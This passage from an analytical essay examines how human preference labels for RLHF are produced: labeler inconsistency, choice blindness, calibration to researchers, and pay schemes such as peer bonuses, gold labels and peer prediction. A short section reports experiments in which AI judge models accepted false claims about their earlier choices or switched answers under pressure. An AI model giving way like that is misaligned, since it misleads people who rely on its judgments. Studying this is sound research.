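The PRISM row is hard to interpret. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% from a pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, and the paper does not explain why this differs from 19.9%. Also, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, participants may have given different scores because they were rating different answers, which was their task in PRISM.

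The stronger evidence is 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical but the two ratings differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers sorted these cases into four types and think designers should handle each type differently.

| Type | What produces the answer | Suggested treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | she has no view, but the task requires an answer | exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
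| Constructed preference | she forms a view on the spot from whatever is salient | improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | she misreads the response or the task | fix the task or screen labelers | 4 |
| Genuine preference | she has a real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | train on it | 1 |

One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude because they can't think of any preference that would explain it. Another participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem balanced or evasive. A third participant gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, which suggests she hadn't read it properly the first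 time. The only example of a genuine preference was a pair of ratings, 63 and 85, for a model that agreed with a statement about insurrection.

These proportions are weak evidence about labels in general. The researchers selected only inconsistent cases, so, as they acknowledge, the 57% share of non-attitudes among them is not a rate for the whole dataset. They also assigned the types themselves, by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or set tasks. This pattern follows largely from how they coded the cases, though they treat it as support for their scheme.

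Menu dependence could also explain the greeting, without assuming a non-attitude. PRISM participants saw several answers to an opening prompt together, so the same "Hi there!" could reasonably get 100 beside three odd replies and 10 beside three charming ones. The researchers matched the prompt, response and model, but not the answers shown beside the response, so this could account for some of these cases.

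All these data are ratings, whereas a comparison label records only an order. Someone who scores everything 30 points lower on a bad day is inconsistent by this measure but would still choose the same responses. A five-point shift in a single rating counts as consistent but could reverse a close comparison.

### Wording, and the harm majorities that flip

For PluriHarms, the researchers compared ratings of differently worded prompts, because nobody had rated the same prompt twice. A single researcher judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent and, in four other pairs, judged one prompt to be clearly more harmful. In the equivalent pairs, a person's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for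 a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. It is hard to see a considered view behind those two ratings. In the other four pairs, 7.9% of people rated the prompt judged more harmful as less harmful than the other by more than 15 points.

According to the paper, removing inconsistent people reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, rather than using repeated items. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected if the prompts that person rated had been grouped at random. They then repeatedly drew five people, took the majority verdict with 50 as the cutoff, and compared the results from all participants with those from the more consistent half. The appendix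 reports counts instead of a percentage. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

This measure can count good judgment as inconsistency. Someone who gives 5 to a parent's question about protecting children online and 95 to a request for grooming tactics has a high variance within that theme, while someone who rates every prompt about children at 90 has a low one. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers take this as a sign that unstable judgments lean towards permissiveness, but it may be that people who condemn whole themes look consistent. So the 18.6% shows that harm verdicts depend on whose ratings designers keep, but not that the discarded ratings were non-attitudes. The researchers did not test whether filtering improves a reward model, and they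 call this an open question.

### Inattention and random utility

A simpler explanation for these inconsistencies is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items, and that they vary with wording and type of content. Passing attention checks is some evidence against inattention, but the variation with content is weaker evidence, since people probably pay least attention to greetings. For training, though, it makes little difference whether a labeler had no opinion or didn't bother to form one, because either way the label carries no information about which response she would think better.

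A more serious objection is that the standard model already allows for variation in people's choices. In a random-utility model, a labeler's evaluation of each response is a fixed score plus a random part that differs from one occasion to the next, and she chooses the response with the higher total. This yields exactly the Bradley-Terry formula if the random parts have a suitable distribution. Someone who reverses herself on a close pair therefore behaves as the model predicts, and designers could add parameters for unreliable people and difficult items.

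Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, where the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently. But they argue that no single noise model fits four types of answer that need different remedies, and they also complain that such models can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference.

I think the objection succeeds for pure non-attitudes, at least for the reward model. If labelers with no view choose at random, their labels push the fitted gap towards zero, which is sensible for a pair nobody has a view on. Such labels waste money and weaken the signal about other pairs, but they don't teach the model anything false. The reply succeeds when labelers who have no ranking still choose in a pattern. If undecided labelers tend to pick the longer response, the model learns that length is good, and collecting more labels only makes it more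 confident.

### Labelers who don't notice a swapped choice

In psychology's choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace what someone chose and ask them to explain the choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this on a labeling task. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. For ten of the pairs, they then saw a page with a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to justify their choice. For four of those ten, the page showed the response they had rejected.

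Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed her the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and she praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu argues that labels therefore don't reflect stable preferences, but a participant can have had a preference and still fail to notice a swap. She had read two unfamiliar texts about a question she hadn't asked, and they were no longer side by side. To catch the swap, she had to remember which text she had picked and trust her memory over what was on the page. Similarly, someone who prefers one of two similar wines at a tasting may not notice when the host pours her the other.

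The justifications support the same conclusion. AI models sorted them by which response they drew on, and Wu checked the results by hand. Of the 182 justifications written by people who didn't report a swap, 69 drew on the response they had originally chosen, although the page showed the other one. These participants still had some of their original reasons in mind. Another 42 drew on the swapped response, and 71 were too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"). The 42 are the best evidence for Wu's view, but they show only that people can find merits in a response when asked to, which they can do even for a response they rank second.

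The experiment does undermine the use of written justifications as evidence of why a labeler chose as they did. If people will justify a choice they didn't make, a sensible explanation doesn't show that the reasons in it produced the label. This also applies to the justifications in the HelpSteer datasets.

Wu's second experiment used 15 AI models, released in 2024 and 2025, as judges. After a model had chosen a response, the experimenter calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Some relied on rereading their earlier explanations to reject the false claim. When Wu allowed only a choice in the first turn, with no explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but pressed the model to reconsider, the median model changed its choice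 91.4% of the time. Replacing people with AI judges would therefore leave a similar problem with stability, but these results are not evidence about human labels.

In the third experiment, Wu trained small reward models on Anthropic's data after reversing a share of the labels at random. Reversing about 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. Reversing a small share of labels barely changed accuracy. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, which designers could easily overlook. Reversals did far more damage when Wu concentrated them on the closest pairs, where labelers are least likely to have a ranking.

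The swap came after the participant had chosen, so her recorded label was still the one she gave. Wu also imposed the reversals in the third experiment and did not measure how often people reverse themselves. For both reasons, these results can't be combined to show that 91% of labels are corrupt. The closest Wu comes to measuring how often people reverse themselves is a comparison with the labels already in the dataset. His participants matched those only 56.1% of the time, but two people with firm and different opinions would also fail to match.

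Designers could check whether a labeler had a ranking by showing her the same pair again later, with the order reversed. Wu leaves such a retest to future work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that the cheapest version would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A labeler who always picks the response on the left would contradict herself on every repeated pair, and one who flips a coin would do so on about half. A labeler who picks the same response both times has some stable basis for her choice, but that basis may be a rule she was told to apply or a settled belief about what the designers want.

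## The label as a prediction of others' judgments, and how checks and pay encourage it

In the business-plan example, the labeler thinks the blunt Response A is better but expects most other labelers to choose the warmer, hedged Response B. If she marks B for that reason, her label is a prediction of their choices. Such labels can be very stable when the labeler has a settled belief about what other people want.

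### Whose judgment she predicts

The labeler may be predicting which response the designers would choose. Her label is then correct if they would choose the same one after reading both, and they can check this by labeling the pair themselves. The label differs from her own evaluation wherever she disagrees with the designers, for example if unhedged forecasts bother them but not her. If their feedback persuades her that hedging is better, she no longer has to predict their choice, because her own evaluation gives the same answer.

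If a labeler is predicting what most others will mark, her label is correct when most of them mark the same response, even if they prefer the other one. Suppose every labeler prefers A but expects the others to choose B. If they all mark B, every prediction is correct and all the labels agree, but nobody has reported her own preference.

A labeler's prediction about users is correct if those users would choose the response she marked. This is different from judging which response would be better for them. She might expect the founder to pick B because it is kinder, and still think A would do him more good. The prediction also depends on which users the designers have in mind, since founders and the general public may choose differently. The designers would have to ask those users to find out whether she was right.

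A comparison label doesn't record how confident the labeler was in her prediction. She marks B whether she expects 51% of people to choose it or 95%. If labelers giving their own judgments would split 70 to 30 in favour of B, but all of them instead correctly predict the majority's choice, every label in the dataset is B.

### Two projects that calibrated labelers to researchers

Designers can't observe why a labeler chose a response, but they can compare her labels with their own, as researchers at OpenAI did in two early projects.

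Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a particular style and to summarize texts. Labelers working through the data company Scale AI saw four versions and picked the best. The researchers gave Scale short instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. Scale used these to teach the task to a few trusted labelers, then collected items on which several of them agreed. It mixed these items into its freelancers' work and removed those who did badly on them. So freelancers had to match the trusted labelers' judgments to keep working on the task.

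This calibration didn't work very well. On summaries of Reddit posts, a labeler and a researcher picked the same version 38% of the time, while two researchers did so 61% of the time and random picks would agree 25% of the time. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones for labelers and researchers, which the appendix lists as agreement between labelers.)

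The model also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers were not evaluating the quality the researchers had wanted the model to learn. They suspected that some labelers mainly checked for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. But the researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and had said nothing against copying, so a conscientious labeler might also have preferred the copies.

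The following year, many of the same researchers tried again with much closer supervision. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, defined the goal as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and said they hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. In paid training, new labelers learned which summary the researchers had chosen for some pairs, and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Afterwards, 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labelers and show them their disagreements. They also held office hours and video calls, and fired the labelers who performed worst.

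The two projects' figures are not directly comparable, because one project used four options and the other used two. The numbers in brackets are rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Project and task | Labeler with researcher | Researcher with researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful story continuations | 44% (25) | 62% (49) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 38% (17) | 61% (48) |
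| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 77% (54) | 73% (46) |

On this scale, researchers agreed with each other about as much in 2020 as in 2019, while labelers agreed with researchers much more than before. The 77% comes from a subset of pairs with many researcher labels. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% for the whole training set, still far above the earlier result.

Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but it could also arise if labelers were predicting the researchers' choices. A labeler who always knew which summary most researchers would choose would match a randomly chosen researcher 84% of the time if the researchers split in the same proportion on every pair, and 73% of the time if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A labeler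 who had adopted the researchers' standards, and applied them as variably as they do, would also match them 73% of the time. Given the margins of error, the observed 77% is consistent with either kind of labeler.

The procedure encouraged both. The researchers explained their choices, which could have changed labelers' minds. But their instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, and described the trade-offs between them as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website." So when two summaries were close in quality, a labeler had little to go on except her sense of what the researchers would choose. Discussion also strongly affected these judgments, raising agreement among researchers to about 95%.

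The labelers' judgments of copied text suggest that training changed what they rewarded. In the 2019 project, labelers preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary in 97% of cases. In the 2020 project, simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts, but the researchers had also changed the selection of posts and the length of the summaries, so training may not explain the whole difference. On news articles, the newly trained labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries. The researchers checked these cases themselves and generally agreed with the labelers, so at least for news, the preference for copied text was not just a labeler's shortcut.

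### A bonus for matching a peer

Stiennon's team paid labelers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed, so a labeler's agreement with the researchers affected whether she kept the job but not what she earned for each label. The incentive to agree is easier to calculate when labelers receive a bonus for agreement.

Suppose a labeler prefers A but expects 70% of her peers to choose B, and the designers pay her 10 cents if her label matches that of a randomly drawn peer. She expects to earn 0.3 × 10 = 3 cents if she marks A and 0.7 × 10 = 7 cents if she marks B. Marking B therefore raises her expected pay by 4 cents. If she sees this as a choice between honesty and money, she marks A only if answering honestly is worth more than 4 cents to her. More generally, if the bonus is b and she expects a share q of her peers to choose B, marking B raises her expected pay by b(2q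 − 1). This gain is zero if she expects an even split and rises to the full bonus if she expects everyone else to choose B.

Many people would turn down 4 cents to avoid lying, but the labeler may not think that marking B is a lie. If designers pay her to match other people's answers, she can reasonably conclude that they want her to predict those answers. The bonus then changes how she understands the question as well as her reasons for answering it.

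The sums are also small. If a labeler judges 20 pairs an hour and expects to be in the minority on five of them, conforming earns her about 20 cents an hour at these odds. The threat of dismissal is a stronger incentive. When a company removes labelers whose agreement falls below some level, a labeler near that level may lose her whole income by reporting one more unpopular opinion. A labeler with a comfortable margin can report hers without risking dismissal, so the same rule can produce sincere labels from one person and predictions from another.

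### How labelers converge on length

To conform, a labeler has to predict what her peers will choose, and she may not be able to do that by reading both responses carefully. She needs a cue that she can see quickly and that others are likely to follow, and length is an obvious candidate.

Suppose labelers earn 10 cents each time they match a peer. All of them begin by reporting their own opinions, and on each pair 60% choose the longer response. Two labelers then agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so each earns an average of 5.2 cents per pair. A labeler who always marks the longer response, without reading either one, matches 60% of her peers and earns an average of 6 cents.

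If half of the labelers discover this, 80% of all labels go to the longer response. Choosing by length then earns 8 cents per pair, while reporting an opinion earns 5.6. Each labeler who switches makes switching more profitable for the others. Once everyone has switched, they all earn 10 cents on every pair, and anyone who goes back to reporting her opinion earns less. Inter-annotator agreement is then 100%, and the labels show only which response was longer.

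*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in conference peer review. If reviewers are paid for agreeing with each other, a reviewer who expects her colleagues to accept nearly every paper can expect to earn more by accepting one she considers weak. Labelers could also use position to agree, for example by always choosing the response on the left, but designers can prevent that by shuffling the order for each labeler. Shuffling doesn't stop labelers from agreeing by always choosing the longer response, because the order doesn't change which response is longer.

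It is hard to tell from the labels alone whether labelers on real projects have converged in this way. Lambert lists preferences for long answers and for responses that begin well among the common biases in comparison data, but sincere labelers could produce both. In the PRISM data, participants rated longer answers higher when judging replies to their own prompts. To show that paying labelers for agreement strengthens the preference for long answers, researchers would have to vary the bonus and see whether the weight labelers give to length changes.

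### Gold labels, wages and pay per item

Designers more often check labelers' answers against gold labels fixed in advance than pay labelers to match a random peer. Gold labels don't shift as labelers change their behaviour, so they can't start the spiral described above. The table shows what each kind of pay encourages a labeler to do if they care only about money.

| She earns... | The best-paid way to work is to... | On a pair that divides people, this favours... |
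|---|---|---|
| an hourly wage | do enough to keep the job | neither response |
| a fee per comparison | decide as quickly as possible | whichever response a quick cue picks out |
| a bonus for matching gold labels | take care over any pair that might be a gold item | the designers' expected choice, if such pairs can be gold items |
| a bonus for matching a peer | guess what the peer will mark | the expected majority |

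The fee per comparison can easily be the strongest of these incentives. If a labeler earns 50 cents per pair, she makes $15 an hour by spending two minutes on each and $30 by spending one. The second minute of reading costs her the 50 cents she could have earned on another pair, far more than the 4 cents at stake in the peer bonus. An hourly wage removes the reason to hurry but gives her no direct reason to try hard, so designers who pay by the hour usually need some other check. Stiennon's team kept only labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers, which restored some of the pressure that an hourly wage removes.

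A small number of gold labels can detect carelessness if the right answers are clear. Suppose 20 of a labeler's pairs have an obviously better response, and she needs to get 17 of them right to earn a bonus. Someone who flips a coin for each pair passes about once in 800 attempts. Someone who reads the responses and gets 95% of such pairs right passes about 98% of the time.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a model of the company and the labeler to derive two rules for choosing these items. The answer should be highly certain, and the item should look like an ordinary one. They selected such questions from comparison data and tested them in experiments with real incentives. They found that the questions revealed labelers' behaviour better than a standard survey check, which tells people to give a particular answer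 to show that they are reading.

Using only gold items with obvious answers also limits the pressure to predict. A sincere labeler who knows about this rule will normally pass, and she has no reason to guess the designers' opinion when a pair is close. If designers instead use close pairs as gold items and treat their own choice as correct, any close pair might be a test, so she has a reason to guess their opinion on all of them. However, when all gold items are clear, a labeler can pass by paying attention to the easy pairs and flipping a coin on the rest.

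The rule that gold items should look ordinary is hard to follow. Scale's test items for the 2019 project came from the original model. As training changed the model, its new responses no longer resembled the test items, so freelancers could in principle tell the two apart. A labeler who can do that can give the expected gold label on the test items and label the rest however she likes. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried asking for ratings from 1 to 10, but when most scores fell on one or two values, such as 7 and 8, a labeler could pass the filter with a simple strategy.

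Agreement with designers is also an imperfect guide to which labels are useful. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of workers who agreed with them less, their reward model did not improve. They had already fired the worst performers, so the result is weak evidence about people who weren't trying. But the labels of the remaining workers who disagreed more with the researchers were apparently not worthless.

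Outsiders can see little of this in current projects. Lambert calls the collection of comparison data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and in 2026 he still treats how labelers' workplaces affect their labels as an open question. By his account, the buyer and a vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. This gives the vendor a reason to find out what the buyer will accept and tell its labelers. Designers may not know how the vendor does this. In the 2019 project, customers could not normally see Scale's quality checks.

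### Checking labelers against themselves

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues ask how a company can pay for careful work it can't observe. In their model, a labeler judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. When she is careful, she chooses Response 1 with probability p, the share of people who prefer it. The company wants to estimate η and to pay her in a way that raises it.

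One method is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. If the expert chooses Response 1 with probability q, the labeler and the expert agree with probability

½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½).

On a clear pair, with p and q both at 95%, a labeler who always takes care agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and a labeler who always flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. A few such pairs are enough to tell them apart. On a close pair, with p and q both at 60%, the careful labeler agrees only 52% of the time, so the expert would need a very large sample to distinguish the two labelers.

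Liu and colleagues estimated how many pairs an expert would have to inspect to assess each labeler in four datasets. In three of them, including NVIDIA's HelpSteer, even the best possible test required between 100 and 500 pairs per labeler. If a labeler produces 1,000 labels a week and the company assesses her weekly, experts would have to inspect a few hundred of those labels each week, and the company could instead pay them to do the labeling. In the fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, a much smaller sample was enough.

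They propose repeating some pairs and checking whether the labeler agrees with herself. The chance of agreement is then

½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ/2 is the chance that a careful labeler reverses her choice. They set δ at 0.02 in one of their calculations, so that a careful labeler repeats her choice 99% of the time. That seems optimistic for close pairs, given how often people in other studies contradicted themselves. But even if she reversed herself on 20% of close pairs, she would be consistent on 80%, against 50% for a coin-flipper. That is still much easier to detect than the difference between 52% and 50%.

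A more serious weakness is the assumption that careless labelers choose at random. Someone who always marks the longer response agrees with herself every time without reading either one, and a bonus for self-consistency would reward her. Unlike a bonus for agreement with other people, though, a self-consistency bonus gives a labeler no reason to abandon an opinion because it is unpopular.

Two simple ways for the company to base pay on the results are to give a fixed bonus if the labeler is consistent on enough of the repeated pairs, or to pay in proportion to the share on which she is consistent. With a fixed bonus, luck matters a lot near the threshold. If the bonus requires 45 consistent answers out of 50, a labeler who is consistent 90% of the time gets it on only 62% of attempts, while one who is consistent 95% of the time gets it on 96%. Liu and colleagues assume that labelers dislike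 risk, so a company has to pay them more to accept this uncertainty.

They compare each scheme with an ideal in which the company observes η directly. With n repeated pairs, the company's loss relative to this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay and 1/√(n log n) under a fixed bonus. Four times as many repeated pairs therefore cut the loss to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to about half under a bonus. No other kind of contract shrinks the loss at a faster rate than proportional pay.

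The result assumes that the labeler can choose any level of care. Earlier work by other economists had shown that a bonus would approach the ideal much faster if she could choose only among a few fixed levels. If she didn't mind risk, proportional pay would reach the ideal with any number of repeated pairs. The conclusions come from theory, simulation and existing datasets, so they give a reason to try proportional pay, but they don't show how labelers respond to it.

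### Peer prediction

A company that wants sincere opinions could also try to base pay on other people's labels without rewarding labelers for guessing the majority. Economists call such schemes peer prediction. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains that in all of them, a person's reward depends only on her own report and her peers' reports, so the designers don't need to know the right answer.

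Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method, which *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) summarizes. The method uses a proper scoring rule, which grades forecasts so that a forecaster expects the best score when she states the probabilities she believes. The designers use a labeler's report to work out what someone with her opinion should expect a peer to report, then pay her according to how accurate that forecast proves.

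Take the labeler who prefers A and expects 30% of her peers to choose it. Suppose the designers know that people who prefer A expect 30% and that people who prefer B expect only 15%. If she marks A, the designers forecast a 30% chance that her peer marks A. If she marks B, they forecast 15%. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the peer actually marked. Since she believes the true chance is 30%, her expected scores are

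- marking A: 0.3 ln 0.30 + 0.7 ln 0.70 ≈ −0.61
- marking B: 0.3 ln 0.15 + 0.7 ln 0.85 ≈ −0.68

Under this scoring rule, a labeler who prefers A earns more by marking A, even if she expects most of her peers to mark B. Her preference leads her to expect A to be somewhat more popular than people who prefer B expect, and the rule rewards her for revealing that. The designers can add a constant to the payments so that no labeler ever owes them money.

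For this to work, the designers have to know the 30% and the 15% before they collect the labels, and they are unlikely to have such figures for thousands of new pairs of responses. The labeler also has to hold the beliefs the designers attribute to her and expect her peers to report sincerely.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which gets around the first requirement by asking another question. Each person gives her own answer and forecasts what share of people will give each answer. An answer earns the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of the forecasts. If 40% of labelers choose A and the average forecast was 25%, A earns ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. If the average forecast for B was 75%, B earns ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. A pays more even though fewer people chose it, because it was more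 popular than people expected.

Each person also gets a separate score for the accuracy of her forecast. This score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. Someone who forecast 25% for A when the actual share was 40% loses about 0.05, whichever answer she gave. A labeler can therefore use what she knows about the majority to improve her forecast score, and give her own opinion as her answer.

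The scheme relies on people treating their own opinions as evidence about others. The labeler who prefers A expects 30% of people to choose it, but she knows that those who prefer B will forecast about 15%. She therefore expects the average forecast to be below 30%, and A to be chosen more often than forecast. Someone who prefers B will expect the same of B, for the same reason. In arguing that honesty is best, Prelec assumes that people start from the same beliefs and differ only because of their own opinions, that there are many respondents, and that the others answer honestly.

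Comparison data rarely has many respondents per pair. When three people label a pair, the share choosing A can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, so luck would largely determine the score. A share of 0 also has no logarithm. Each labeler would have the extra work of making a forecast for every pair. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) objects to the scheme partly because it requires these complicated reports, and proposes a version of peer prediction designed for comparisons.

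### Peer prediction for comparisons

*Carrot and Stick* scores each comparison using two related ones. Suppose a labeler prefers Response A to Response B. If she is right, A is probably good and B is probably poor, so a third response, C, should be more likely to beat B than to beat A. One peer compares C with B, and another compares C with A. The labeler gets a bonus if the peer who saw B prefers C, and an equal penalty if the peer who saw A prefers C. If everyone marks the first response listed, the bonus and the penalty cancel out.

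In the scheme's mathematical model, sincere reporting gives labelers the highest expected payment of any strategy they could all follow. But labelers in the model can rely only on their opinions, and real labelers can also see which response is longer. Suppose the designers choose the three responses at random, and labelers who report sincerely identify the better of two responses 80% of the time. With a bonus and a penalty of one unit, sincere labelers earn an average of 0.12 units per comparison. If they all choose by length instead, they earn about 0.33, because people make fewer mistakes about length than about quality. The scheme stops labelers from coordinating on position but still rewards them for coordinating on a visible feature that ranks all the responses.

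Chen, Feng and colleagues instead pay people simply for agreeing with their peers about which item in each pair is better. They identify conditions under which each person does best by answering sincerely if everyone else does. The items must look equally promising before anyone evaluates them, people's errors must not depend on which item is which, and each person must be more likely to perceive the true order than the reverse.

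For example, suppose A and B are equally likely to be better and each labeler correctly identifies the better one 80% of the time. A labeler who thinks A is better expects a peer to agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). She never has a reason to think her opinion is in the minority, so she loses nothing by reporting it. Under these conditions, an honest report is also best for a labeler who dislikes risk, because it gives her at least as good a chance as any other report of reaching any given level of pay.

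The labeler with the business plan doesn't meet these conditions. She sees that B is warmer and knows that many people like warmth, so she expects to be in the minority before she compares the responses on their merits. Her disagreement with her peers also isn't an error about which response is better by a shared standard, since she may care more about directness than they do. When people hold different values, paying her for agreement still rewards her for hiding hers.

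Chen, Feng and colleagues also recognize that people could earn at least as much by all reporting the same fixed ranking. To prevent this, they suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses each labeler sees. Shuffling is easy, but rephrasing may change what the labeler is supposed to judge. A and B differ mainly in tone, so rephrasing them enough to hide the tone would remove the difference she was asked to evaluate.

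There is little evidence that either scheme works for comparison labels. *Carrot and Stick* tests its scheme on data about people's sushi preferences and data from the music site Last.fm. Chen, Feng and colleagues used simulated rankings and the sushi data. Those tests can show how a scheme would score existing reports, but not whether labelers would change their reports to earn more. Neither group tested its scheme, or the truth serum, by paying people to compare model responses.

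*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 study that gives some reason for caution. Gao and colleagues recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly. They explained the game in general terms and showed players what each report could earn. The players soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more. People whose pay gave them no incentive to be truthful reported more truthfully than the players. The game was much simpler than comparing two pieces of business advice, which probably made it easier to coordinate. But labelers also repeat the same task for weeks, and Stiennon's team gave theirs a shared chat room for discussing difficult comparisons.

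## The label as the application of guidelines

Designers who don't want labelers to guess what other people would choose can give them written criteria to apply. A label may then record what those criteria imply about the two responses, regardless of what the labeler thinks of them.

### A test for guideline application

A label is an application of the guidelines if the labeler would change it when the guidelines changed but her own views did not. In the business-plan example, the labeler prefers the blunt Response A but marks the hedged Response B because of a guideline against unhedged predictions. If the designers reversed that guideline, she would mark A.

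This labeler follows a guideline she disagrees with. A colleague who likes hedged answers would also mark B, and would still mark B if the designers deleted the guideline. But if the colleague would mark A under the opposite guideline, she is applying the guidelines rather than giving her own evaluation. To tell whether people who agree with the guidelines are applying them, we therefore have to ask what they would do if a guideline were reversed, as well as what they would do without it.

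| She marks B because she... | If the designers deleted the guideline, she would mark... | If they reversed it, she would mark... |
|---|---|---|
| follows a guideline she rejects | A | A |
| follows a guideline she endorses | B | A |
| prefers B and ignores the guideline | B | B |
| prefers B, and no guideline covers the pair | (nothing to delete) | (nothing to reverse) |

When no guideline covers the pair, the labeler has to use her own judgment. The designers could still change her label by writing a new guideline, but that would only show that she would follow one if it existed.

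A labeler who tries to predict the designers' choice would also respond to a change in the guidelines, because the change is evidence of what they want. Her labels would differ from those of someone applying the guidelines only when the text and the designers' wishes differ. Suppose a misprint makes the guidelines favour unhedged predictions, but she knows from earlier feedback that the designers want hedged ones. She would mark the unhedged prediction if she were applying the text and the hedged one if she were predicting the designers' choice.

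### Inviting opinions or applying one belief

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels on questions where people reasonably disagree. In descriptive annotation, designers invite labelers to answer from their own beliefs, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, designers choose one belief, write it into the guidelines and ask every labeler to apply it. A researcher studying how views of hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its own content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general, but they criticize datasets whose designers never chose between them, because the labels then neither capture the range of opinion nor encode one belief consistently.

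Disagreement means something different in each approach. Suppose 70 of 100 labelers mark B and 30 mark A. In a descriptive project, this split may be what the designers wanted to find out. Some of the 30 may have misread a response, but the labels don't show which ones. Low agreement is therefore a poor measure of data quality, and a majority vote discards the minority's opinion. In a prescriptive project, all 100 labelers had to apply the same guidelines, so either 30 of them made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear about this pair. Röttger and colleagues think the designers should then correct the labels or rewrite the guidelines.

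The Bradley-Terry loss turns this split into the same score gap in both projects. The gap is a fair summary of divided opinion, but if the guidelines clearly favour B, it is too small, because 30 errors have pulled it towards zero. NVIDIA keeps only the three most similar labels for each pair. This makes sense if the labelers are applying guidelines, since the outlying labels are then probably mistakes. If the labelers are giving their own opinions, it discards the unusual ones.

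Röttger and colleagues tested whether guidelines produce agreement. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The last column shows agreement as a kappa score.

| Question | Supporting text | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
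| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

With only a short definition, people asked about criteria agreed with each other no more than people asked about their feelings, and the posts that divided one group didn't differ systematically from those that divided the other. The people asked about criteria probably relied on their own views because the definition left too many cases undecided. Designers therefore can't assume that labelers are applying criteria just because the question mentions them.

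The detailed guidelines made a large difference. The 20 labelers would hardly have agreed so well if they had ignored them, though their agreement doesn't prove that they gave the answers the designers intended. Designers should expect less agreement in comparison data, because comparing two responses on several qualities is harder than judging one post against one definition.

### InstructGPT's changing priorities

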